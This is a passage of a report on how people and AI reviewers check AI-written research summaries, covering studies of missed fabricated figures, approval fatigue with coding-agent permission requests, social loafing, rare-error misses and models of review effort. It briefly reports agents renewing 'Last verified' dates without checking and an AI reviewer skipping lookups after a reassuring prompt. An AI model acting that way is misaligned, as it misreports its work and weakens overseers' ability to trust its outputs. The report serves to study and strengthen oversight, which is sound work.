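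When answers were lists or summaries, people who could read the whole article tended to be more accurate than those given passages, although this difference could be due to chance. A passage may leave out the sentence or footnote that shows what a number refers to. When passages didn't show whether an answer was correct, people seem to have leaned towards rejecting it, which would explain why this group rejected more correct answers than any other.

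The catch rates also cover only responses from participants who had opened the supporting material. Irons and colleagues excluded all other responses and replaced participants who repeatedly failed to open it. In an office, a reviewer can approve a summary without ever opening the source.

### Reading with nothing to check against

People who review by eye have much less information to judge from. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people to rate answers to general questions from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), without any sources. Each person saw six true answers, six with subtle falsehoods and six with blatant ones. For a question about what colour the Sun looks from space, for example, the true answer was white, the subtle falsehood was pale violet, and the blatant one was a neon green that space agencies were keeping secret.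 About half of the participants also saw a warning that answers might be inaccurate.

| Average rating | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle falsehoods | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatant falsehoods | 2.56 | 2.30 |

People noticed a difference, and the warning helped slightly without making them distrust true answers. But even with the warning, their average rating for subtle falsehoods stayed on the "accurate" side of the scale's midpoint. Readers may also have known something about these subjects, so a subtly wrong percentage from a housing evaluation would probably be harder to spot.

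Many people seem to rely on this sense of oddness. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), slightly under half of the students' comments on how they spot false AI answers mentioned something illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. Nearly a fifth mentioned answers that were too long, too general or off topic. A fabricated number that is precise, relevant and believable has none of these signs.

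Even people with time and a reason to be careful can miss errors in AI answers. In *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, Dang and Nguyen describe econometrics coursework in which 211 second-year economics and management students at King's Business School in London had to assess an answer written by ChatGPT. Only 20% identified its error. The two researchers' article for Innovation News Network, *Are we prepared for the looming shadow of AI hallucination?*, explains that the question was worth 15% of the mark and that the instructions told students to judge the econometrics and ignore the style. The students could also consult their course materials.

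The 20% figure comes from one error in one answer, so it mostly reflects how hard that error was to catch. The error was also about the subject matter rather than a false statistic, and the answer came from ChatGPT 3.5 in August 2023. The differences between students are more informative. Those with strong marks, good writing and a sceptical view of AI did better, while skill at applying memorised knowledge helped less. After feedback, students who had missed the error did as well in the final exam as those who had caught it, which suggests that teaching can close at least some of the gap.

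False claims can also affect what people remember about their evidence. *When Hallucinations Travel* describes two experiments, with 295 and 242 people, in which participants read standardised information about medicines and an AI reply containing false claims of varying severity, then chose a medicine. In the first experiment, more severe falsehoods changed how people understood a risk and made them more likely to confuse the AI's claims with the original information. An invented causal mechanism led to especially strong confusion. In the second, participants talked through their decisions. Those who had received more severe falsehoods used more of the AI's material in their reasoning, questioned it less and relied less on the original evidence.

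The participants were making decisions about medicines, not acting as reviewers. But the result suggests that anyone who reads a polished summary before the source may remember the summary's figure as something they saw in the source, particularly if the summary also explains it. Writing down the page and the value while the source is open is safer than confirming a figure from memory.

### Confident reviewers who checked the wrong thing

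In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's program had a silent fault, meaning that it passed the automatic tests but broke one of the written requirements. Participants had everything they needed to find these faults, and the researchers had told them that the tests covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee a correct program.

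Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39%. In most of the other cases they had checked something, but it wasn't what they needed to check:

| How far the checking got | Tasks with a silent fault, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did any check beyond the automatic tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
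| Fixed the fault | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more faults in other ways, through a general check and by reading the code.)

In one task, a program meant to total a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, producing the kind of wrong number that could end up in a report. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero. Many participants did only general checks, much as a reviewer of a research summary might reread a paragraph or confirm that a link opens. In five cases, participants produced a result that exposed the error but didn't recognize its significance.

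Participants' confidence did not indicate whether a fault remained. In 34 of the 43 tasks where one did (79%), participants rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, averaging 4.1 when they found the fault and 3.5 when they missed it. A sign-off form would probably be more informative if it asked reviewers which figures they traced, and to which page, instead of whether they are satisfied.

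Participants spent almost twice as long on tasks where they succeeded (10.8 minutes) as on tasks where they failed (5.8 minutes). Some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair, so the difference doesn't show that slower reviewers would catch twice as many errors. In the emissions experiment, people spent about 55 seconds on a table whether their judgement was right or wrong.

Success rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier programs actually performed. Their checks became better targeted, though no more frequent. Practice may account for some of the gain, and one participant said they suspected a trap. An obvious failure may also make people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task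 came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people.

The overall rate depends on the particular faults, since participants fixed 75% of those in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. Reviewers can also run a program to see what happens, which they can't do with a published statistic. The finding that applies best to checking statistics is that a reviewer's activity and confidence are poor evidence of an adequate check.

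### What review by eye can and cannot catch

People reading a summary without its sources can judge whether its figures seem plausible. This can expose figures outside the range they expect, such as the scores that experts found implausible in Chen and colleagues' study, but it misses wrong figures that seem credible, which can still do serious damage. If the charity funds only schemes that cut gas use by at least 10%, changing the true 9% to 12% reverses its decision, and readers have no reason to question the figure.

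Readers can also compare one part of a document with another. They may find percentages that add up to 130, a total smaller than one of its parts, or a number that changes meaning between pages, as the $200 billion did in EY's report.

*Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations*, Dang and Nguyen's paper on the student experiment, is another example and contains two contradictions. According to its text, 23 students in a follow-up survey had been told how badly their year had done at spotting the AI's error, and they were less confident than the 20 who hadn't been told. In the paper's table, the 23 are the students who hadn't been told, and the informed students are much more confident, at 3.35 out of 4 against 1.69. The two column headings were probably swapped. The paper also gives 20% as the share of students who failed to detect the error in one place, and as the share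 who succeeded elsewhere. A careful reader can find both contradictions from the paper alone, but needs the survey data to be sure whether the text or the table is right.

Comparing instances of a figure can't reveal an error that is the same in all of them, as in the Boeing example and the files at Failure-First. A pipeline that passes on a false figure unchanged will produce a more consistent document than one in which a later agent corrects it in only one place. Wang and colleagues similarly note that a software integrity check can confirm that a stored item is intact even though the item is wrong.

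Opening a link shows only that the page exists, though it can feel like checking the source. The page may not support the claim, as with most of KPMG's accurate references. Searching the page for the number is better but can miss a misattributed figure, so the reviewer also has to read the row, the column heading and any footnote.

The charity's summary could contain any of these errors, and each check would find a different set of them:

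| Error | Reading for plausibility | Comparing pages | Opening the link | Reading the number and its label in the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas use fell by 90% in 2023, stated throughout | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gas use fell by 12% in 2023, stated throughout | No | No | No | Yes |
| The 14% belongs to 2022 on one page and 2023 on another | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A $310 saving, cited to a study that doesn't exist | No | No | Yes | Yes |
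| A real figure adjusted for the weather, where the summary needs the unadjusted one | No | No | No | Only if the reviewer knows the difference |

"Yes" means an attentive reviewer could find the error, but the emissions experiment shows that many people will miss some errors even with the right table in view. The other columns are still needed alongside the last one, because a source can itself contain an absurd number, and a reviewer who only matches values would approve it.

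### Whether experts would do better

Few of the participants in these experiments were experts, so the results may not apply to experts. Beck and colleagues accept that researchers and specialists might behave quite differently from people who do small online tasks for pay. Irons and colleagues expect that professional data curators, who care about the quality of their data and know how their sources are organised, might be less willing to accept an AI's explanation.

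There is some evidence that people who know the subject catch more errors. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners fixed 17% of silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The groups were small, with only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. But the trend fits the results from King's Business School, where stronger students were more likely to find ChatGPT's mistake. Familiarity with AI agents made no difference to how many faults people fixed, so experience with these tools is a poor substitute for knowing the subject.

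Even the advanced programmers missed more than 40% of the faults in short programs that they could read and run. The scholars in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* also rarely caught invented citation details.

How much expertise helps probably depends on the error. In the emissions experiment, ordinary people with the table on screen caught around four in five of the altered digits and misplaced numbers. A specialist would have helped most where ordinary people did worst, on the figures that broke the rules and on BlackBerry's Scope 2 emissions. This suggests that a careful non-specialist with the sources open could check the values, years and labels in a research summary, so that a specialist could spend their limited time checking whether each number measures what the summary needs.

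## How human checking changes with repetition and with several reviewers

Most participants in those experiments worked alone, in a single sitting, and saw wrong answers often. A reviewer at work may check the same pipeline's output every week for a year, find hardly any errors, and share the job with colleagues. These conditions can all weaken a check, even when the reviewer has the sources and knows how to use them.

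### How a staged check lapses

Suppose the housing charity now commissions a summary every week. One reviewer compares the extraction notes with the sources, and another reads the draft. In the first month, the first reviewer traces all 40 numbers in each set of notes and finds one small mistake. That is a fair reason to trust the agents a little more, so by the third month the reviewer traces ten numbers and skims the rest. When a funding deadline arrives, the reviewer marks the notes as checked without opening a source. The second reviewer sees this, assumes the numbers are sound, and concentrates on the prose.

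Reviewers rarely hear about the errors they miss. If they stop checking the agents' notes, they find no errors, just as they would if the notes were perfect, so the agents can seem reliable. The finished summary can then have two approvals even though neither reviewer checked the numbers.

The example is invented, but some evidence supports its steps. In Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, the time people spent on each table fell from 71 to 48 seconds. According to interview studies cited in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), hospital staff who double-check medication doses may neglect the second check under time pressure, feel less responsible for it, or defer to a senior colleague.

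However, faster checking isn't always worse. In Cymek's first experiment, 60 people searched simulated X-ray images for about an hour. Their average time per image fell from 8.80 seconds in the first quarter of the images to 6.91 in the last, but the number of targets they found didn't fall significantly. On average, they tended to disagree that their effort had dropped over time. A shorter check is therefore a warning sign to follow up, but asking reviewers whether they still try as hard is a poor way to do so.

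### Approving an AI coding agent's requests

The largest dataset on repeated approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before it acts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, put the figure at 97%.

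A high approval rate proves little by itself, because if 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous request replaced an ordinary one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

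The decline is consistent with repetition dulling attention, but each tester saw only one dangerous request, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests, which would exaggerate the effect of repetition. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group. Repetition can't explain why about five in six testers approved the dangerous request even early in a session.

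Anthropic designed the test and published these results to argue for a product feature that replaces most manual approvals, so it had an interest in showing that people handle those approvals badly. The testers worked in a practice environment where none of their own projects were at risk, which may have made them less careful than real users.

About 62% of the real users had at some point turned the requests off or told the agent to stop asking about a common type of action, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests off. Users rejected 39% of whole plans but only 3% of single requests. This may be because people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones, but they can also reject a plan simply because they would prefer another approach.

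Approving an action differs from checking a number. A permission request interrupts someone who wants the work to continue, whereas a reviewer of a research summary has usually set aside time to read it. On the other hand, an attentive person could recognise the danger in Anthropic's test from the request itself, without opening a source. The 13.6% therefore doesn't show what share of false figures reviewers catch, although a similar decline over a long session is plausible.

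### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

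In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs found a larger gap across millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been less familiar or harder to recognise, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

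One challenge to this research is that people may see a rare target but answer too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people caught many of their misses when they could correct their previous answer. But haste doesn't seem to be the full explanation. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, note that the effect persists when people have to wait before answering, and that it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute missed rare targets mainly to mind wandering.

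All of these experiments involved searching pictures. A reviewer who opens the source for every statistic works more methodically, so the rarity of errors may matter less. It probably matters more to a reviewer who skims a table for anything odd.

If the same miss rates applied to figures, fewer errors would still remain after review when agents were more accurate. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 figures. If 500 are wrong and the reviewer misses 7% of them, 35 errors remain, compared with three if ten are wrong and the reviewer misses 30%. But the reviewer would then catch only 70% of the errors instead of 93%, so an organisation that measured its reviewers when errors were common would overestimate the share they catch when errors are rare.

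### What a second reviewer adds

Two people who each have an independent 70% chance of catching an error should together have a 91% chance of catching it. But knowing that somebody else is also checking can reduce a person's effort, which psychologists call social loafing.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested people who had to cross-check an automated system while doing other tasks. People who shared the check with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs together did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, partners no longer loafed, and pairs outperformed individuals.

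Cymek's two experiments in 2024 gave weaker results. Participants searched 320 simulated X-ray images for the letter E, which appeared in 10% of them. In the first experiment, the second inspector couldn't see the first inspector's marks. Cymek had predicted loafing but found none. Pairs found 71% of the targets, while people working alone found 40%.

In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that Cymek had scripted but that they believed came from a partner. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the images, but all nine targets in the last quarter were left unmarked.

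| | Working alone | First inspector | Second inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per image | 7.62 seconds | 8.89 seconds | 7.02 seconds |
| Targets found in the last quarter, out of 9 | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 |
| False alarms in the whole session | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. The differences in the number of targets found could also be due to chance. The experiment did not reproduce the large drop in effort that an earlier study had found among second checkers who were doing other tasks at the same time. But it had only about 20 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Pairs again found far more targets than individuals.

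Other studies that Cymek reviews also have mixed results. In the one most similar to reviewing a summary, people checked a document for errors after somebody else had checked it. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first checker was highly reliable, but not when the first checker was less reliable. In another study, people who inspected images of a copper component for flaws found just as many when they expected a second inspection as when they worked alone.

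Second checkers seem most likely to loaf when the first checker looks reliable, when they can see the results of the first check and when they are busy. These conditions apply to many people who receive a polished summary from a pipeline with its own reviewer agent. An automated partner can apparently have the same effect as a human one. In another study by Cymek and colleagues, which The Psychologist describes, 42 students inspected images of circuit boards for defects. Students working with a robot partner found an average of 3.3 of the five defects the robot had missed, while students working alone found 4.2, according to Talking Logistics' *"Social Loafing" in Human-Robot Teams* (2023).

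An easy precaution is to have the second reviewer trace the figures before seeing which ones the first reviewer approved. The evidence for it is modest. Cymek cites a breast-screening study in which hiding the first reader's result led to marginally more detections and slightly more false alarms.

### When there is more to check than reviewers can manage

Even careful reviewers have limited time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as:

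*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

Here *V* is the number of items that need review in a given period, *L* is the time needed to review one properly, and *C* is the reviewers' available time. If the charity's reviewer has 20 hours a week and needs ten minutes to trace a figure, they can trace 120 figures, or three summaries of 40. If the agents produce ten summaries a week, the reviewer must either leave 280 of the 400 figures unchecked or spend only three minutes on each figure. Naito argues that review becomes nominal when the workload stays above capacity in this way, because approvals continue without the scrutiny they are supposed to represent.

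Hiring more reviewers may only delay the point at which the workload outgrows their capacity. If capacity starts at *s* times the workload and stays fixed while the workload grows at a yearly rate *g*, the workload reaches capacity after ln(*s*) / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 30% growth, doubling the number of reviewers delays this by 2.6 years.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on the assumptions. Naito calls the model uncalibrated, and if capacity grows at least as fast as the workload, the workload never overtakes it. The argument is also about institutions such as patent offices and scientific journals, which can't control how much other people submit. The charity can commission fewer summaries or ask for fewer figures in each.

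There is some evidence that professionals become less thorough when they have less time. Naito cites research on patent examiners, whose promotions reduce the hours they get for each application. After a promotion, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are, on average, less likely to be valid.

Software projects show that review can become less thorough without becoming less common. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed code changes in open-source AI projects from early 2024 to mid-2026. Throughout that period, somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detected AI use. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of their 2024 rate for these changes, and to 36% for changes with detected AI use.

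Regular contributors were submitting far more code by then, with a median increase of 183%. Reviewers may therefore have written as many comments as before, spread over more lines. Cleaner code could also have needed fewer comments. The data don't show that more errors got through, but they do show that a count of completed reviews can miss a large fall in scrutiny.

### Proposed remedies

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) is a position paper that proposes many ways to keep reviewers attentive but doesn't test them. Nobody seems to have tested any of the remedies below on people who check AI-written research summaries. Experiments on other tasks directly support only two of these remedies, planted errors and individual feedback.

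| Remedy | How the charity could use it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Put known false figures into the notes and count how many the reviewer catches | Mixed results in visual search |
| Individual feedback | Tell each reviewer how many errors they caught and missed | Removed loafing in one laboratory task |
| Tracking time and disagreement | Record the minutes spent per figure and the share of figures rejected | Untested |
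| Expiry dates | Require a new check of each verified figure after a set period | Untested |
| Rotation and breaks | Change reviewers regularly and limit the length of sessions | Untested for this purpose |
| Separate reviewers | Give approval to somebody who doesn't benefit from quick publication | Untested |
| Comprehension audits | Ask the reviewer to explain a figure without help from AI | Untested |

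**Planted errors.** Becker and colleagues added displays with known targets to a search task and, after people answered, showed them where each target was. In an experiment with 32 students, this raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6% without significantly increasing false alarms. But in another experiment, planting one kind of target didn't help people find a different kind. So a charity that planted only invented figures might not help its reviewers catch misattributed ones.

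The experiments also used many planted targets, with up to one added display for every three real ones. At that rate, a summary with 90 figures would need 30 planted errors. A few planted errors would still help measure how well reviewers are doing, but might not make the reviewers more alert. Somebody would also have to keep a list of the planted figures and remove every one before publication.

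Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but increased false alarms. A breast-screening study gives its main result in its title, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols: Inserting Catch Trials Does Not Improve Sensitivity over Double Screening*. The study compared catch trials with having two readers, so it doesn't rule out a benefit for one reader working alone.

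The 2018 monitoring study is the best evidence for making reviewers individually accountable. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and relied less on automation. Beck and colleagues' bonus for the top 10% didn't improve accuracy, so a prize may not have the same effect. Planted errors would make individual feedback practical, because whoever planted them would know which ones each reviewer had missed.

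Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and for reviewers who disagree with the agent less and less. Either pattern may mean that reviewers are checking less carefully, but reviewers may also have become more efficient, or the agents may have improved. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such tracking is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer with a target of ten minutes per figure can leave the page open for that long without checking the figure. The records are most useful for deciding which reviewers' work to recheck against the sources.

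Failure-First proposed expiry dates, but its agents could have renewed them without checking the figures, as they did with the "Last verified" date. Each renewal would need a note of the page and value that the reviewer found. Expiry dates are also more useful for a count in a live database, which goes out of date, than for a correctly labelled figure for gas use in 2022, which doesn't.

**Rotation and breaks.** Shorter sessions might achieve little. The refusal rate fell during Anthropic's test, but even if a break completely restored the testers to their early performance, they would still approve about 83% of the dangerous requests. Rotation may also bring in a reviewer who knows less about the subject. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people spend some time doing the work without AI, so that they keep the skills they need to judge it.

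A project manager who needs the summary by Friday has a reason not to find problems in it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who approves an output should not benefit from its approval, and that organisations should drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. This makes sense, but a reviewer with no stake in the outcome can still be inattentive, and the charity may have nobody else who knows the subject.

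Bodkin and colleagues designed comprehension audits for companies that use AI to do AI research. Independent auditors choose a piece of work and, at short notice, question the people responsible for it in a meeting of up to about 90 minutes. Those people have to explain the work without relying on AI for answers. If they can't, the company pauses any release that depends on it until they can. Auditors rotate between teams. Failing an audit doesn't lead to disciplinary action, so staff have less reason to hide what they don't understand.

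Auditors need only a sample to detect a widespread problem. If staff would fail on a proportion *f* of their work, *n* random audits have a 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ chance of finding at least one failure. Reaching a 99% chance takes 17 audits if the failure rate is 25%, and 90 if it is 5%.

Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has real-world experience with these audits. They estimate that a three-month pilot would take auditors about 1,000 hours, far more than a housing charity could manage. A small organisation could instead pick three figures from an approved summary and ask the reviewer where each came from, what it measures and which year it covers. A reviewer who can't answer probably didn't check the figures, but even one who can may have accepted a wrong number, so the person asking should open the source too.

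## Models of how much a reviewer checks

A reviewer with limited time has to decide how long to look for errors. Several researchers have modeled this decision mathematically, and their models can be used to calculate when checking is worth the time and what happens if the reviewer misjudges the AI. Nobody has fitted these models to people who check research summaries, so their assumptions need to be compared with the experiments on people.

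### The best time to spend on a check

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. A reviewer receives a draft that contains at most one important error and decides in advance how long to check it. The model uses five quantities:

- *q* is the chance that the draft contains an error.
- *V* is the number of minutes the reviewer spends checking.
- *k* is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
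- *R* is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error.
- *c* is the number of minutes that a missed error costs later, whoever has to spend them.

If there is an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − exp(−*V*/*k*). This is 63% after *k* minutes and 86% after 2*k* minutes, so each extra minute adds less to the chance than the one before.

Finding an error saves *c* − *R* minutes. The first minute of checking is therefore worth about *q*(*c* − *R*)/*k* minutes, and checking pays only if that is more than one. This gives a threshold for the error rate:

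*q*₀ = *k* / (*c* − *R*)

Above the threshold, the reviewer should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute later. The best checking time is:

*V* = *k* ln(*q*/*q*₀)

In Lijo's example, *k* is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so a missed error costs ten hours. The threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%. Suppose that 10% of drafts contain an error, but one of two reviewers believes the rate is only 1%:

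| Average per draft | Knows the rate is 10% | Believes the rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 12.3 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Repairs | 0.9 minutes | 0.2 minutes |
| Later cost of missed errors | 5.1 minutes | 50.8 minutes |
| Total | 18.3 minutes | 51.8 minutes |
| Drafts that go out with an error | 0.85% | 8.5% |

The overconfident reviewer appears to save 12 minutes per draft but takes up about 33 minutes more of the organisation's time. Overestimating the error rate tenfold would add only about 7 minutes, so trusting the AI too little is safer than trusting it too much. However, the model leaves out false alarms. In the emissions experiment, sceptical people missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures.

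### Faster work that is no cleaner

In this model, a better AI doesn't necessarily lead to fewer errors in the finished work. When the drafting agent's error rate is above the threshold, a reviewer who knows that rate checks until the remaining risk falls to *q*₀. If the agent's error rate drops from 10% to 1%, the reviewer cuts the check from 12.3 minutes to 0.8, and 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. Errors in the finished work become rarer only when the agent's own rate falls below 0.85%, at which point the reviewer doesn't check at all.

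Faster checking reduces errors in this model. If the charity's agents linked every figure to its exact place in the source, *k* might fall from 5 minutes to 1. The threshold would then be 0.17%, and the best check of a draft with a 10% risk would take about 4 minutes.

Lijo hasn't tested this prediction, and studies of people give mixed support. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), people solved mazes with an AI's suggested exit. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the AI's path was drawn on the maze than when it was written as a list of directions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. A wall in a maze is obvious once someone looks at it, but people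 can disagree about whether an agent's assumption is reasonable.

A better AI can make the finished work worse if the reviewer's trust grows faster than the AI improves. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) shows this in a model of workers who divide limited effort among projects. Lijo's formulas give a similar result. If the agent's error rate falls from 20% to 10% while the reviewer's estimate of it falls from 20% to 1%, the share of drafts that go out with an error rises from 0.85% to 8.5%.

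### How many clean audits would justify skipping review

Under Lijo's rule, a reviewer can stop checking once the error rate is below *q*₀, but someone must first show that it is. If the true rate were exactly *q*₀, the chance of finding no errors in *n* audited drafts would be (1 − *q*₀)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *q*₀, that chance must be no more than 5%, which takes about 3/*q*₀ audited drafts, all free of errors (352 in the example).

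A charity that commissions one summary a week would need almost seven years to collect 352 clean audits, and the agents would probably change several times in that time. Even then, if auditors catch only 70% of errors, those audits would show only that the true rate is below about 1.2%, which is above the threshold.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the model on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed short briefs that another AI had drafted from company filings. Each brief gave three figures for each of three companies. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs, such as a number from an old period or another company, so most of the errors were misattributed figures. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and needed nine lookups to check a whole brief. In its prompt, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes, so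 a full check was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer looked something up in all 40 drafts and no errors got through. When the prompt gave a false rate of 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of the 40, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. Based on the time values in the prompt, the false rate saved about 21 minutes per brief but led to a loss of 135 minutes.

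The reviewer corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the mistake, and missed errors only when it never opened the relevant line, so it hadn't become worse at recognising errors. Warning it to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with this warning, it described the rate as unverified but checked nothing.

In a separate test with truthful rates, 96% of reviews used either no lookups or all nine, although the formula predicts that checking increases gradually. Nine lookups caught every planted error, so the test couldn't show whether a better drafter leaves the final error rate unchanged.

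This experiment tested only one AI reviewer, so it provides no direct evidence about people. The reviewer's prompt included the costs and an error rate, and people at work rarely have either. The results are more relevant to pipelines with a reviewer agent, where a reassuring sentence about an earlier agent's accuracy could be enough to stop the reviewer from checking.

The experiment also shows that skipping review can be justified without hundreds of audits. At its 4.5% threshold, about 67 audits that found no errors would have been enough. The drafting agent made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, but those briefs used standard figures from company accounts, which are much easier to extract than findings from a varied set of housing studies.

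### Whether people weigh effort in this way

Some evidence suggests that people check more when they gain more from it. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people either $0.01 or $0.50 for each maze they answered correctly, and people accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes at the higher rate. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a redesigned incentive also reduced overreliance among 180 people. The bonus in the emissions experiment had no such effect, but only the top 10% could earn it, while everyone in the maze experiment earned money for each correct answer.

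Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed people who deliberately checked less when a task was unimportant or they were short of time. Others didn't notice at the time that they had become less careful. One started checking more only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Lijo's model covers deliberate choices but not people becoming less careful without noticing.

The formula for finding errors is harder to defend because it implies that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any error. In the emissions experiment, people caught only 31% of the figures that broke the rules, and more time would not have helped someone who didn't understand those rules. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between total time and accuracy, although more time was associated with fewer missed errors in a model that adjusted for personal characteristics.

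Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, allow for errors that no amount of review would catch. This weakens the claim that a better AI makes work faster but not more accurate. If a fifth of errors are uncatchable and the other values stay as in Lijo's example, an AI with an error rate of 10% would leave about 2.8% of drafts wrong after the optimal amount of review. A better AI, with an error rate of 2%, would leave about 1.2% wrong.

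Rarity can have the opposite effect. Lijo assumes that *k* stays the same as errors become rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When students knew that only 10% of the cells were cancerous, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. If *k* doubled as an AI's errors became rarer, the threshold would double to 1.7%, and more errors would get through. Sorting images of cells is very different from tracing figures to a source, so the size of this effect on research summaries is unknown.

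The assumption of at most one error also fits a single figure better than a whole summary. If each figure independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a summary of 40 figures has a 33% chance of containing at least one error. A reviewer who thinks of the agents as "99% accurate" may therefore spend far too little time checking the summary.

### When somebody else pays for the error

Lijo's reviewer counts all the time lost to a missed error, including other people's, but a real reviewer may count only their own. Suppose the reviewer in the example would personally spend only 60 of the 600 minutes. The reviewer's threshold is then 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer has no reason to check any of them, and all of those errors go out.

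*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies this conflict between workers and institutions. In its model, a small change in the AI or in a worker's ability to find errors can make the worker switch abruptly from checking the AI's output to accepting it unchecked. This can happen even if the worker is neither careless nor wrong about the AI. A better AI can therefore lower the quality of some people's work.

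A backlog has a similar effect. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, time spent on one draft delays every other draft in the queue, so reviewers check only the drafts that seem riskiest. When risky drafts became more common in one simulation, the level of risk at which a check was worthwhile rose from 10.6% to 32.9%, so reviewers passed more drafts unchecked even though more needed checking. The simulation used settings that Bartolucci and Vivo chose, not data from a real office.

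Paying reviewers for accuracy may not get them to check carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. When the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer can earn almost the whole bonus by approving everything.

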